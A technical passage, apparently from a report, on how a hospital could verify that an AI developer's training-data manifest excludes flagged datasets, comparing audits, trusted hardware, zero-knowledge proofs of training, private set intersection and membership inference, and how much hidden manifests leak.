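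A proof of inference would remove the need to trust hardware. The developer commits to the weights and proves in zero knowledge that those weights produced a given answer from a given request. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to generate the proof. TrustBOM's prover needs almost a second of GPU time for one package's hashes, which an ordinary processor computes in well under a millisecond. Provers designed for neural networks are more efficient, but a single answer from a large model involves trillions of multiplications. A hospital might reasonably ask for proofs of a few answers, chosen at random after the developer has sent and signed them. If it announced its choice beforehand, a dishonest developer could use the logged model for those requests and another model for the rest.

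### Versions of the hazard list

The hospital also has to keep track of which version of the list it asked about. Suppose a curator publishes version 41 of a hazard list on 1 March and adds X in version 42 on 8 March. On 9 March the developer sends a proof that its manifest contains nothing on version 41. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover X. A buyer who sees only "no flagged components, 9 March" will probably assume that it does.

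Each answer should therefore include the list's version, date and hash. Nguyen and colleagues already make their program output a hash of the identifiers it checked. If the hashed data also contained the version and date, nobody could relabel an old result. In zkSBOM, a customer's query contains only a vulnerability's number, so if the public database later adds another affected package under that number, an old answer will seem to cover it. The customer should keep the list of identifiers along with the proofs.

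If answers aren't cryptographically tied to queries, an attacker may be able to swap one answer for another. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found this weakness in the database responses of SecureDNA, which companies that make DNA to order use to check orders against a secret list of hazards. If a company ever reconnected within the same secure session, an attacker could replace a "match" with a "no match" without breaking any encryption. The current software doesn't allow such reconnections, so this was a weakness and not a working attack. An exclusion proof for a single item avoids the weakness, but a signed summary of many proofs must include the hash of the query to avoid it.

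### Who controls the list

Anyone who can flag a component can cause problems for every developer that used it. A competitor might report a harmless dataset, or a publisher might flag an old release to sell licences for the new one. So neither the developer nor its rivals should control the list of flagged components, and each entry needs a named submitter, a reason and a date.

In SecureDNA, a curator decides what goes on the list, and a biosafety officer can give a qualified customer a signed token that permits an order despite a match. A similar arrangement could be used for training data, since one developer may have permission to use records that another took without permission. The developer with permission would give the hospital an inclusion proof and the exemption, and the hospital could judge both. One weakness of SecureDNA is that every part of the system depends on root certificates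 issued by a single foundation.

Contesting a bad entry is awkward when manifests are secret, because a developer that objects to listing X more or less admits to having used X. A trade association or a lawyer could file the objection without naming the developer, and the curator could review disputed entries on a schedule, even if no one has filed an objection. If an objection succeeds, the curator should mark the entry as withdrawn in the next version and leave earlier versions unchanged, so that the hashes in old answers still match a published list.

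### Secret hazard lists

Some hazard lists are too dangerous to publish. A list of papers and datasets that would help someone build a biological weapon would also show that person what to read. Naming a package with an unannounced vulnerability alerts attackers before a fix exists. Organisations that keep hashes of child-abuse images don't want offenders to test whether an altered image still matches. An ordinary query is a problem in all these cases because it reveals to the developer what is on the list.

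SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that hiding the list was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues still consider hiding it an important goal, because some newly discovered hazards are not widely known and anyone who knew which variants of a hazard the list contained could order one that it lacks.

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the entries their lists share while keeping the others hidden. The oldest method uses the same exponentiation as the VRF described earlier, with F again as the hash function. The developer picks a secret number a, and the verifier picks a secret number b.

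1. For each flagged item y, the verifier computes F(y)ᵇ. It sends the results to the developer in a random order.
2. The developer raises each of them to the power a, which gives F(y)ᵇᵃ, and returns them in the same order.
3. For each manifest entry x, the developer computes F(x)ᵃ and sends the results, also in a random order.
4. The verifier raises these to the power b, which gives F(x)ᵃᵇ, and looks for values that appear in both sets of results.

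The order of the exponents doesn't matter, so X produces the same value twice if it is on both lists. The verifier learns which flagged items matched and how many entries the manifest has, while the developer learns only how many items the verifier asked about. A saved copy of the exchange has the same long-term weakness as the VRF, so a verifier with a secret to protect for a long time should prefer one of the newer protocols whose security relies on other mathematical problems.

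*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which works in a related way. A DNA synthesis company cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each one. Key servers transform the disguised pieces with a secret key, without seeing the order. The company then sends the transformed pieces to a database that holds the hazards in the same transformed form and reports any matches. Even the database's operator doesn't need to know what the hazards are. But in this system the party under scrutiny gets the result, so it can map the list by trying one piece after another. SecureDNA limits the number of queries for this reason. Sherman and colleagues found that the servers never verified who was querying them, so an attacker who lured a company to a corrupted server could use up that company's query allowance instead of their own. Version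 1.1.0 of the software includes the fix they proposed.

### Tying the developer's input to its commitment

PSI alone doesn't prove that a manifest is complete, because each party chooses its own input. A developer that used X can leave it out, and the verifier will find no match. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard definition of security against cheating doesn't rule this out, because it allows a dishonest party to pick any input. The verifier can also cheat by entering the names of ten thousand well-known datasets instead of a hazard list, which would reveal much of the manifest.

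In Gong and colleagues' protocol, both sides publish a Merkle root in advance and hand over the path for each of their entries before the comparison. The protocol takes around two seconds with about 65,000 entries a side. It seems a poor fit for manifests, however, because the paths contain bare hashes of the entries, so the other side could guess an entry and check its hash. A party could also hand over valid paths and then use different entries in the comparison, since the published steps don't appear to check that the entries are the same.

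In *PICS*, by Goel, Miao and colleagues, each side publishes a 32-byte commitment to its set, which it can reuse with many partners. During the comparison, the two sides prove that their messages agree with their commitments. One motive was Apple's 2021 plan to compare users' photos with known child-abuse images. Apple dropped the plan after an outcry, in which critics feared that it could use different image lists for different users. With PICS, everyone can see that the list's commitment stays the same. A trusted curator could also sign the commitment, which would assure a developer that the hospital is using the real hazard list and not a list of guesses.

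| Entries on each side | Plain PSI | PICS |
|---|---|---|
| About 65,000 | 11.5 MB, 1.6 seconds | 18 MB, 2.2 seconds |
| About 1 million | 76 MB, 9.6 seconds | 144 MB, 14.5 seconds |
| About 17 million | 991 MB, 140 seconds | 2,020 MB, 219 seconds |

The times are for 32-core machines on a fast local network. Tying both inputs to commitments takes roughly twice as much data and one and a half times as long, which is practical even at the level of single notes.

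The more serious problem is that in PICS only one side, the receiver, learns the result. The protocol forces the receiver to use exactly the set it committed to, but lets the sender leave entries out. If the developer is the sender, it can drop X without the hospital ever knowing. If the developer is the receiver, it has to use its whole manifest, but it learns which secret hazard it matched, and the hospital has to trust it to report the result truthfully. Goel and colleagues leave enforcing the stricter rule on senders as an open problem. *Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster protocol, which Goel and colleagues estimate takes two seconds for a million entries, but it also commits only the side that learns the result.

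*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) suggests an arrangement that suits the hospital better. A server compares its own set with a client's encrypted query, and trusted hardware signs a record of the computation. If the record includes the commitment to the server's set, the client can reject any answer that comes from a different set. If the developer ran the server, the hospital would get the result and the developer would have to use its committed manifest. This arrangement requires trust in the hardware.

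Whichever protocol they choose, the two sides have to watch for a second commitment. PICS and zero-knowledge sets use different commitment formats, so a developer could commit to its full manifest in one and to a shortened manifest in the other. The developer therefore has to prove that both commitments contain the same entries, or let an auditor compare them.

### Refusals

A developer whose manifest contains X can admit this with an inclusion proof or decline to answer. PICS allows either side to decline, and Sorger and colleagues want suppliers to be able to end a customer's access when the business relationship ends. A hospital may therefore lose the right to ask while it is still running the model, unless its contract guarantees answers for as long as the hospital uses the model.

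A developer may refuse a query for innocent reasons. It may limit the number of queries, because a customer that asks enough of them can reconstruct the manifest. Its server may be down, or the hospital may have asked about an identifier that isn't on any agreed list. The rarer these innocent refusals are, the more strongly a refusal suggests that the developer used X. Suppose 5% of developers used X and all of them refuse, while 10% of the others refuse for innocent reasons. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer used X from 5% to about 34%. If only 1% of the others refuse, it raises the probability to about 84%.

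The hospital can reduce innocent refusals by settling, before it buys, which lists the developer will answer for, how many queries it will accept, and how soon it must reply. The developer should also sign a receipt for each question so it can't claim the question never arrived. If it then declines a question that the rules allow, the hospital should treat the model as not cleared of X, and can offer to let an independent auditor privately inspect the disputed entry. The hospital shouldn't announce that the model contains X, since even at a probability of 84%, it would wrongly accuse about one such developer in six.

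The developer also shouldn't be able to choose which entries of a list to answer. Otherwise, it could train on a flagged component, skip that entry, and still collect valid exclusion proofs for the others. A buyer who sees only those proofs can't tell that an entry was skipped.

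## Checking that the committed manifest is true and complete

If a developer leaves X off its manifest before committing to it, the exclusion proof for X still passes. Sorger and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and their threat model excludes attacks by the program that generates the SBOM. Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer as malicious and in full control of its own servers, but they assume that its build pipeline turns the software into the right tree, and they rely on periodic audits to support that assumption. A developer that controls its servers will usually control its pipeline too, so TrustBOM's protection against omissions comes almost entirely from the audits.

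Sorger and colleagues suggest generating the SBOM under hardware attestation or in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Either would show that the list came from running a known program on the given code. This works for packages because source code and build files name the packages they need, but a model's weights don't list its training data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that a model can have identical parameters whether or not a particular record was in its training data. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the training itself, which is easiest to get from the developer's own records.

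### Auditing the developer's records

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and gets full access can compare the manifest with what the developer stored, downloaded and trained on. The auditor first recomputes the commitment from the readable manifest and checks that it matches the published one. Otherwise the developer could show the auditor a full list and answer customers from a shorter one. Storage logs show which files the training jobs opened. Download logs and invoices show which datasets and base models came from outside, including any the developer has since deleted. The training configuration lists the data sources and how much the developer drew from each.

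An auditor can detect an omission by comparing totals, even without looking for a particular dataset. Each training step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of records. The manifest in the hospital example lists 12 datasets of 200,000 notes, or 2.4 million notes in all. Suppose the training log shows 40,625 steps of 64 notes for a single pass through the data. That is 2.6 million notes, 200,000 more than the manifest lists, which is the size of one more dataset. If the developer lowered the step count to hide the gap, the count would no longer match the saved copies of the model or the bill for computing time.

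An auditor who can open the files can also compare their contents with X, and so could discover that `dataset:medtext-tools/discharge-corpus@1` is a renamed copy that the developer had missed.

Nguyen and colleagues call for one audit per version of the pipeline, because the same automated pipeline builds every release. The pipeline also records hashes of the source code, the packaged software and the SBOM next to the tree's root, which the auditor can use for comparison. Model training is less uniform, because a large training run may happen only once and engineers may change the mix of data partway through. The auditor therefore has to examine each run separately.

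Nguyen and colleagues concede that periodic audits can't give continuous assurance, and that a developer could pass every check and then deploy different software. If the hospital holds the weights, the hash in the transparency log prevents that substitution. The harder problem is that the developer keeps most of the records. It could delete an access log, or train on a machine the auditor doesn't know about. Records held by others, such as a cloud company's bills and access logs, are harder to falsify. The developer could also publish a hash of its own logs every day during training. It couldn't rewrite the logs after that, but it could still leave something out before publishing the hash.

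### Recording the data in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can produce the list during training. The training program runs inside the protected hardware and hashes each file it reads. At the end, the hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, the starting weights, and the final weights, along with a commitment to the list of file hashes. If the program has no other source of data, a file missing from the list can't have affected the run.

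Each part of that statement prevents a form of cheating. If it left out the starting weights, a developer could train on X elsewhere, load the resulting weights, and have the hardware certify a short, clean run on top of them. Someone also has to review the program to check that it doesn't fetch data over a network or contain data in its own code. If the run starts from another company's base model, the statement doesn't cover anything that happened before the run.

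The hardware for this exists. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which Intel's processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPUs. The system also encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. A remote verifier checks separate signed reports for the virtual machine and the GPU.

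The overhead also looks manageable. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds less than 7% overhead when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers prompts, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Training sends much more data between GPUs, so its overhead could be higher.

Developers with older GPUs would need another arrangement. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) presents one for differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Training a large model entirely inside a protected processor is often impractical, so the protected processor keeps only the model state, the random numbers and the update step. It sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them.

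If the protected part recomputes a fraction q of the steps, a developer that cheats in k steps escapes detection with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ.

Suppose the verifier rechecks 1% of steps. A developer that secretly uses notes from X in 500 steps has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection. If it uses them in only 10 steps, the chance is about 90%. Spot checks will therefore probably catch the secret use of a whole dataset but miss the use of a few records.

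Physical attacks are a greater concern here than in ordinary cloud computing. Trusted hardware usually protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine, but here the developer has a reason to cheat and may own the machine. The TEE.fail paper showed in October 2025 that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could recover the keys with which the hardware signs its statements. The researchers used stolen keys to pass off unprotected machines as protected ones, including machines with Nvidia GPUs. A developer with such a key could sign a statement about a training run that never took place.

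Training in a data centre that the developer doesn't control reduces this risk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the commercial products as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators, so a developer could rent such machines without physical access to them. The hospital would then have to trust the cloud company not to help the developer.

### Proving the training run

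A proof of training removes the need to trust hardware. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, state the relation that such a proof covers. The public part consists of two commitments, C_M to the model and C_D to the dataset. The developer proves that it knows a model M, a dataset D and random values r and ρ for which

C_M = Com(M; r),  C_D = Com(D; ρ)  and  M = Train(D).

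Here Com is the commitment function and Train is a training procedure that both sides know. The developer can't leave out a dataset it used, because training on the remaining data would give a different model.

To exclude X, the developer would also prove that no record in D has a hash on X's list. Melissaris and colleagues mention using this kind of combination to show that a model contains no copyrighted material. Because the proof would hash the records themselves, the developer couldn't hide flagged records by mislabelling them, but could by rewording them.

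Eisenhofer and colleagues built a similar combination for people who ask a company to delete their data. The company first proves that it trained the model on a given dataset, then proves that it removed the person's record and updated the model correctly. It has to supply new proofs after every later update, or it could quietly put the record back. The system doesn't stop a company from adding the same data again under a new identifier, because another user might honestly have contributed an identical record. Re-adding data this way is close to the problem of renamed copies. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks.

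Floating-point arithmetic complicates these proofs. Melissaris and colleagues point out that results can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so there is no single correct run to check against. Their system covers XGBoost, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees. They rewrote XGBoost to use fixed-point numbers, and its accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard version.

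For large neural networks, the obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof, which has to cover every calculation in every training step. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved each step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists much longer times for two systems from 2024. Kaizen needed 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters, and ZkAudit needed 328 seconds for one with 3.5 million. The networks have different designs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but at Kaizen's rate a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove.

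This is far from the scale of the largest models. For a rough estimate, suppose a model has a trillion parameters and trains on batches of 4 million tokens. If the work grows in proportion to both, and a token counts as one example, a single step would take about 200 years to prove on the same hardware, even at zkDL's rate. Developers could split the work among many machines, but a training run has many thousands of steps.

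### Two faster systems that prove less

Some recent systems are far faster because they leave the training steps out of the proof. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, aim to show that a language model's answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset. The developer fine-tunes a base model and calculates ΔW, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. For each layer, it also combines ΔW with a vector v to get a single number,

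B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩,

where v comes from random values that the developer used in its commitments. It then proves four things: that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, that B is correct, and that the proof belongs to this particular prompt and answer.

Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. The proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds to make and 1.06 seconds to check on a laptop.

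None of the four statements involves the training procedure. The developer can calculate B for the difference between any two sets of weights, so it could get a signature for a clean dataset, fine-tune on X, and still produce a proof that passes. The formal security definition leaves the same gap, since it counts a proof as forged only if the proof contains a dataset description that the authority never signed. Namazi and colleagues claim that their system binds the model to its training data, but the published steps don't support that. Even if they did, showing that a model was trained on an authorised dataset wouldn't show that it was trained on nothing else.

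zkLLMPoT stands for a "proof of training", but what it proves is how a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose some text S. The developer proves that

v = L(f(S)),

where f is the committed model and L is a score that the auditor chose in advance, such as the average error in predicting the next token. The order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the text.

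For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They estimated these times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial inputs, rather than timing a complete proof. The developer must also commit to the weights once, which takes roughly 130 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about a day and a half on one of the A100 GPUs they used.

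Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate does not guarantee a model's provenance. The hospital can't use it to check whether the manifest is complete, but could use it to test a hidden model for signs of X. Liang and colleagues suggest using the error on a single text as such a test.

### Testing the finished model

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they have trained on better than new text, which usually contains a few surprising words. The Min-K% method therefore takes the K% of tokens in the text to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A score above a chosen threshold suggests that the model trained on the text.

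Suppose a note has ten tokens and K is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is about −3.5. If it gave them 0.3 and 0.5, the score is about −0.9. With a threshold of −2, only the second result would suggest that the model had seen the note.

A developer that won't release its weights can prove the outcome in zero knowledge. The protocol in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* reveals whether the score passed the threshold but hides the score and the probabilities. Making the proof takes about three seconds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens. This proof covers only the scoring. The developer must also prove that the committed model produced the probabilities, because otherwise it could make them up. In the paper's tests on 32 processor threads, proving this for just 16 tokens took 104 seconds with GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds with GPT-2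 Large, both tiny models by current standards.

The zero-knowledge proof makes the score trustworthy, but the score remains weak evidence of membership. A model can easily predict a discharge letter full of standard phrases even if it has never seen the letter. Training on similar material also makes unseen text easier to predict. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's error on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A model trained on other hospitals' notes would probably predict X well too. A note that appeared once among billions of records may affect the model too little to detect, so a low score is also poor evidence that the developer left the note out.

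The hospital can learn more by testing many notes together. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of unseen notes, a clean model would produce about 10,000 false alarms on the 200,000 notes in X, so one flagged note is weak evidence. The publisher of X could supply a comparison group of unreleased notes from the same hospitals and years. If the test flags 15% of the notes in X but only 5% of the comparison group, the model probably trained on X or a copy of it.

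This test doesn't depend on the manifest, so it can catch both a deliberate omission and a renamed copy. But it can't show whether the notes came from the developer's own data or from the base model. It also requires a well-matched comparison group, since a difference in formatting or dates could produce the same gap.

### Forged training logs

A developer facing a positive test could offer its training log as a defence. For each step, the log contains the batch of records and the weights before and after the step. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that each result is within a small distance ε of the logged weights. The auditor has to allow this tolerance because rounding differs between machines.

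*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to forge such a log. Each training step updates the model's weights using the average gradient of a batch of records. A record's gradient describes how small changes to the weights would change the model's error on that record. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient. In a one-dimensional example, four records with gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 average 5, and so do four others with gradients of 3, 4, 6 and 7. A developer that trained on the first batch can hide the record with gradient 8 by logging the second batch instead.

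For a real model, at each training step that used record x, the developer samples many batches without x and picks the one whose average gradient is closest to the original batch's. The forged log then records a run that never used x and ends at nearly the same weights.

Kong and colleagues could forge valid logs for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The forgeries also largely withstood five standard membership-inference attacks. The method failed for outliers, presumably because no other records had similar gradients.

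They present the technique as a way for a developer to answer an accusation of training on x. If the same model could have come from data without x, a positive membership test doesn't prove that the developer used x. But the result also weakens the developer's own evidence, because its training log shows only that training without x could have produced the model. The developer could have made the same log after training on x.

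Forging therefore defeats an exclusion claim when the developer supplies the log after training, chose the batches itself, and has enough records like the flagged one in the remaining data. Kong and colleagues removed only one record at a time. Hiding all of X would be harder, because the developer would have to replace about one note in thirteen throughout the run. It might still succeed if its other datasets contained similar discharge letters.

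A zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't solve the problem by itself. The developer could retrain on the forged batches and ship the resulting weights. It could then truthfully prove that those weights came from data without x, even though it had used x to choose the batches.

### Committing before training

The developer also has to give up control over the order of the records, because the forged batches contain only permitted records and committing to the data before training doesn't rule them out. After it commits to the data, the developer should take a random seed from a public source it can't influence and use the seed to set the starting weights and the order of the records. Each step then has only one permitted batch, so the developer can't search for a convenient substitute.

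Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed checks of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer commits to its random seed in advance and later gives the verifier a transcript of the run. The verifier can also test saved copies of the model. Models temporarily overfit to data they have just seen, so a saved copy should do unusually well on the batches that the transcript lists just before it. If it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else. The checks caught every attack then known from the literature on training logs. However, the verifier needs to see the training data, so in practice the auditor would run these checks.

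Even with a fixed order, a developer may be able to hide small amounts of data. In a batch of 4,000 records, a single record contributes roughly 1/4,000 of the average gradient. If rounding differences are that large, the developer could add one flagged note to the batch without failing the check. Hiding 200,000 notes would be harder, because each batch would contain hundreds of them. Exact arithmetic, as in the fixed-point version of XGBoost, would remove the need to tolerate rounding differences. Liang and colleagues also mention work on making training on ordinary hardware repeatable enough for an auditor to replay.

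None of this helps with an existing model, because it is too late to commit before training. The hospital's best option is then probably an audit combined with a membership test on X and a comparison group. For the next version, the hospital could require the developer to commit to its data and take a public seed before training.

| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Whom the hospital trusts | Feasible for the largest models? |
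|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of storage, download and training records | Omitted data that left traces; renamed copies, if the auditor compares contents | Training on undisclosed machines; falsified records | The auditor and whoever keeps the records | Yes, with a separate audit for each run |
| Training in a TEE | Any file that the training program read | Data behind the starting weights; reworded copies | The hardware maker, the program's reviewer and whoever has physical access | Probably, but the overheads above are for inference |
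| Commitment and public seed before training, with replayed steps | Large-scale use of undeclared data; forged logs | A few records hidden within the rounding tolerance | The auditor and the source of the seed | Partly, since the auditor needs similar hardware and can replay only a sample |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Any undeclared record in the proved run | Data behind the starting weights; reworded copies | The proof software and its cryptographic assumptions | No |
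| Membership inference | Data that left a strong trace, including through copies and base models | Data that the model saw rarely | Whoever chose the comparison texts and the threshold | Yes, with access to token probabilities; zero-knowledge versions are at an early stage |

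## Measuring what still leaks when the manifest is hidden

A developer that follows the rules for a usable manifest lists every alias, every part of a collection and every known ancestor of its base model. This makes an exclusion proof more useful to the hospital, but each answer also leaks information about a larger share of the list that the developer wanted to keep private.

The guarantee that Micali and colleagues define for zero-knowledge sets covers the proofs but not the answers, so if a thousand truthful answers are enough to work out the manifest, even a perfect zero-knowledge set reveals it. Open Merkle paths, unsalted roots and ordered sets leak further information.

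### What one answer implies about other packages

Public registries show which packages need which others, so an answer about one package often settles the question for several. Sorger and colleagues estimated how many. They assume a customer with perfect download statistics and consider three kinds of relationship:

- **Descendants** are the packages that a package brings with it, directly or through other packages. If a package is present, so are its descendants.
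- **Peers** are packages that one package needs to have installed alongside it. `express-session` is a plug-in for the JavaScript web framework `express`, so if the plug-in is present, the framework must be too. If the framework is absent, so is the plug-in.
- **A unique ancestor** is the only package that depends on a given one. If A needs B and both have exactly 100 downloads, nobody is downloading B for any other reason, so a product that contains B also contains A.

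Let D be the average number of descendants, N the average number of peers, and u the probability that a package has a unique ancestor. An inclusion proof for a package without a unique ancestor reveals its D descendants and its N peers, each with D descendants of its own. If the package has a unique ancestor, the customer learns of that ancestor and everything the ancestor brings with it. The ancestor has D descendants on average, but the customer already knew about one of them, so the gain is 1 + (D − 1) = D. Together, the two cases give an expected leakage of

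L(in) = (1 − u) × [D + N(1 + D)] + uD.

An exclusion proof rules out fewer packages, because something else in the product could still bring in most of the descendants. It rules out only the descendants that no other package needs, which the model puts at uD on average. Replacing D with uD, and counting the unique ancestor where there is one, gives

L(ex) = (1 − u) × [uD + N(1 + uD)] + u(1 + uD).

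To estimate D, Sorger and colleagues took the 10,000 most used packages in each of four ecosystems, installed each one in an empty project and counted what came with it. They dropped duplicates and packages that took more than five minutes to resolve. Go and Rust's package manager, Cargo, don't record peers.

| Ecosystem | Packages measured | Descendants (D) | Peers (N) | Further components revealed by an inclusion proof | Further components ruled out by an exclusion proof |
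|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 8,613 | 120.10 | – | 120.10 | 1.21 |
| Go | 8,792 | 51.21 | – | 51.21 | 0.52 |
| Maven | 6,209 | 21.38 | 0.65 | 35.78 | 1.00 |
| npm | 7,242 | 13.78 | 0.24 | 17.29 | 0.42 |

With u = 0.01, the npm figures work out as follows:

L(in) = 0.99 × (13.78 + 0.24 × 14.78) + 0.01 × 13.78 = 17.29

L(ex) = 0.99 × (0.138 + 0.24 × 1.138) + 0.01 × 1.138 = 0.42

Sorger and colleagues did not measure u. They assumed that unique ancestors are about ten times rarer than peers, and a value of 0.01 reproduces all their published results. The value of u hardly affects the inclusion figures, but the exclusion figures depend heavily on it. For Cargo, which has no peers, the exclusion formula reduces to u(1 + D). If 5% of packages had a unique ancestor instead of 1%, the result would be about 6 instead of 1.21. They also conclude that an exclusion proof leaks at most one further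 component, but their figure of 1.21 for Cargo exceeds that limit and fits only their statement elsewhere that it leaks fewer than two.

The exclusion formula probably undercounts. If A can't work without B, then proof that B is absent rules out A, whether or not other packages also need B, but the formula counts A only when B has no other ancestor. Each dependency gives one package an ancestor and another a descendant, so across a whole ecosystem the average package has as many ancestors as descendants. Proof that every version of a package is absent could therefore rule out dozens of others. The undercount is smaller for an ordinary vulnerability query, because the proofs cover only the affected versions and A could be using a patched one.

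Ruling out a hundred packages reveals little when a registry holds a million, but learning that a hundred are present is more serious. Among zkSBOM's four test projects, uv is written in Rust and has 466 components, so an average Cargo inclusion proof would reveal about a quarter of its list. An average npm inclusion proof would reveal less than 1% of Strapi's 2,308 components. These averages probably overstate the leakage from a single proof, since real customers don't have perfect download data and some of the peers are optional. The customer also can't tell exactly which versions the product uses, because most packages accept a range of versions of their dependencies.

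### What a base model or a web corpus gives away

Identifying the base model reveals more than identifying any other entry in an AI manifest. If the developer proves that it used a particular base model, the hospital also learns that model's licence, its predecessors, the training data its makers disclosed and, in most cases, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

How much an inclusion proof reveals about the rest of the manifest depends on how openly the included model was documented. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the public ancestry of 15 model families by hand. It traced OLMo 3, a fully open model, to 270 datasets, 163 other models and 71 websites, although some of these lie behind its benchmarks and not its training data. It traced Llama 3 to 17 datasets and Qwen3 to 6. Most of the difference probably comes from disclosure. A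 developer that builds on a well-documented model can answer more questions about its ancestry, but a single inclusion proof reveals far more of the manifest.

A competitor can automate the search for a model's ancestry. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built an AI agent that follows references through papers, model cards and code. For four model releases, it found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI check confirmed against the cited sources. One chain linked the research model DR Tulu to training data made with a literature-search tool, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The original developers didn't know about some of the dependencies the agent found. So a competitor that learns which base model a developer used may infer an ingredient that the developer never listed. If the developer then gives a valid exclusion proof for that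 ingredient, the competitor has found a gap in the manifest.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that *Tulu 3 Datasets*, a collection on Hugging Face, contains 32 datasets, so an inclusion proof for the collection would reveal all 32. Most of the other collections in the study had only one member, and dependencies between datasets were much harder to trace than those between models.

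Missing records limit these inferences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% named a training dataset. Where the metadata exists, a program can follow it from one model to the next until it finds nothing new, as *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) did for 3,988 models and 708 datasets. Nobody seems to have measured D, N and u for AI manifests, so there is no AI counterpart to the table for packages.

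Exclusion proofs are likely to leak more about AI models than about software, because many models draw on the same few sources. Hong and colleagues list Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the most common sources. If the manifest includes the base model's known training data, a proof that Common Crawl is absent also rules out every base model and dataset known to derive from Common Crawl.

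Suppose, using invented numbers, a competitor believes the developer started from one of 20 public base models, all equally likely. All 20 models' training data is public. Sixteen used Common Crawl, and three of the other four used Wikipedia. The manifest lists the base model's data, and the developer's own 12 datasets draw on neither source.

1. The developer proves that Common Crawl is absent. Four candidates remain, and the probability of each rises from 5% to 25%.
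2. The developer proves that Wikipedia is absent, which leaves one candidate.
3. The competitor looks up that model's documentation, which names 30 datasets, and adds all 30 to its reconstruction of the manifest.

Two exclusion proofs have revealed the base model and 30 datasets, although neither proof was about any of them. The developer happened to pick one of the few models without Common Crawl, and a rarer answer reveals more because it rules out more candidates. If the developer had picked one of the sixteen models with Common Crawl, it would have given an inclusion proof, and the competitor would still have had sixteen candidates.

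The marker for missing information has a similar effect. If the developer can prove that `unknown:training-data` is absent from the manifest, the base model is probably one of the minority with documented training data. The hospital needs this answer, but a competitor can use it to rule out most of the models on Hugging Face.

### Asking about every public name

The most direct way to recover a hidden manifest is to ask about everything that could be on it. Sorger and colleagues measured 0.4 milliseconds per proof for large batches. At that rate, a competitor with unlimited access could test a million names in under seven minutes. Testing the 97,940 Hugging Face models that Erfan and colleagues studied would take 39 seconds. The competitor would then know which of the public names it tried are on the manifest, with a proof for each.

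Even a large service can fail to stop this kind of search, as WhatsApp did. Its app checks which of a user's phone contacts have accounts, so anyone using it can find out whether a given phone number is registered. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, used published number formats and some knowledge of which ranges are in use to cut the possible mobile numbers worldwide from 646 billion to 63 billion. They then tested all of them from one university server with five accounts, at more than a hundred million numbers an hour, and found 3.5 billion users. They made no effort to hide, but WhatsApp neither blocked them for the search nor effectively slowed them down. They later worked with the company and confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

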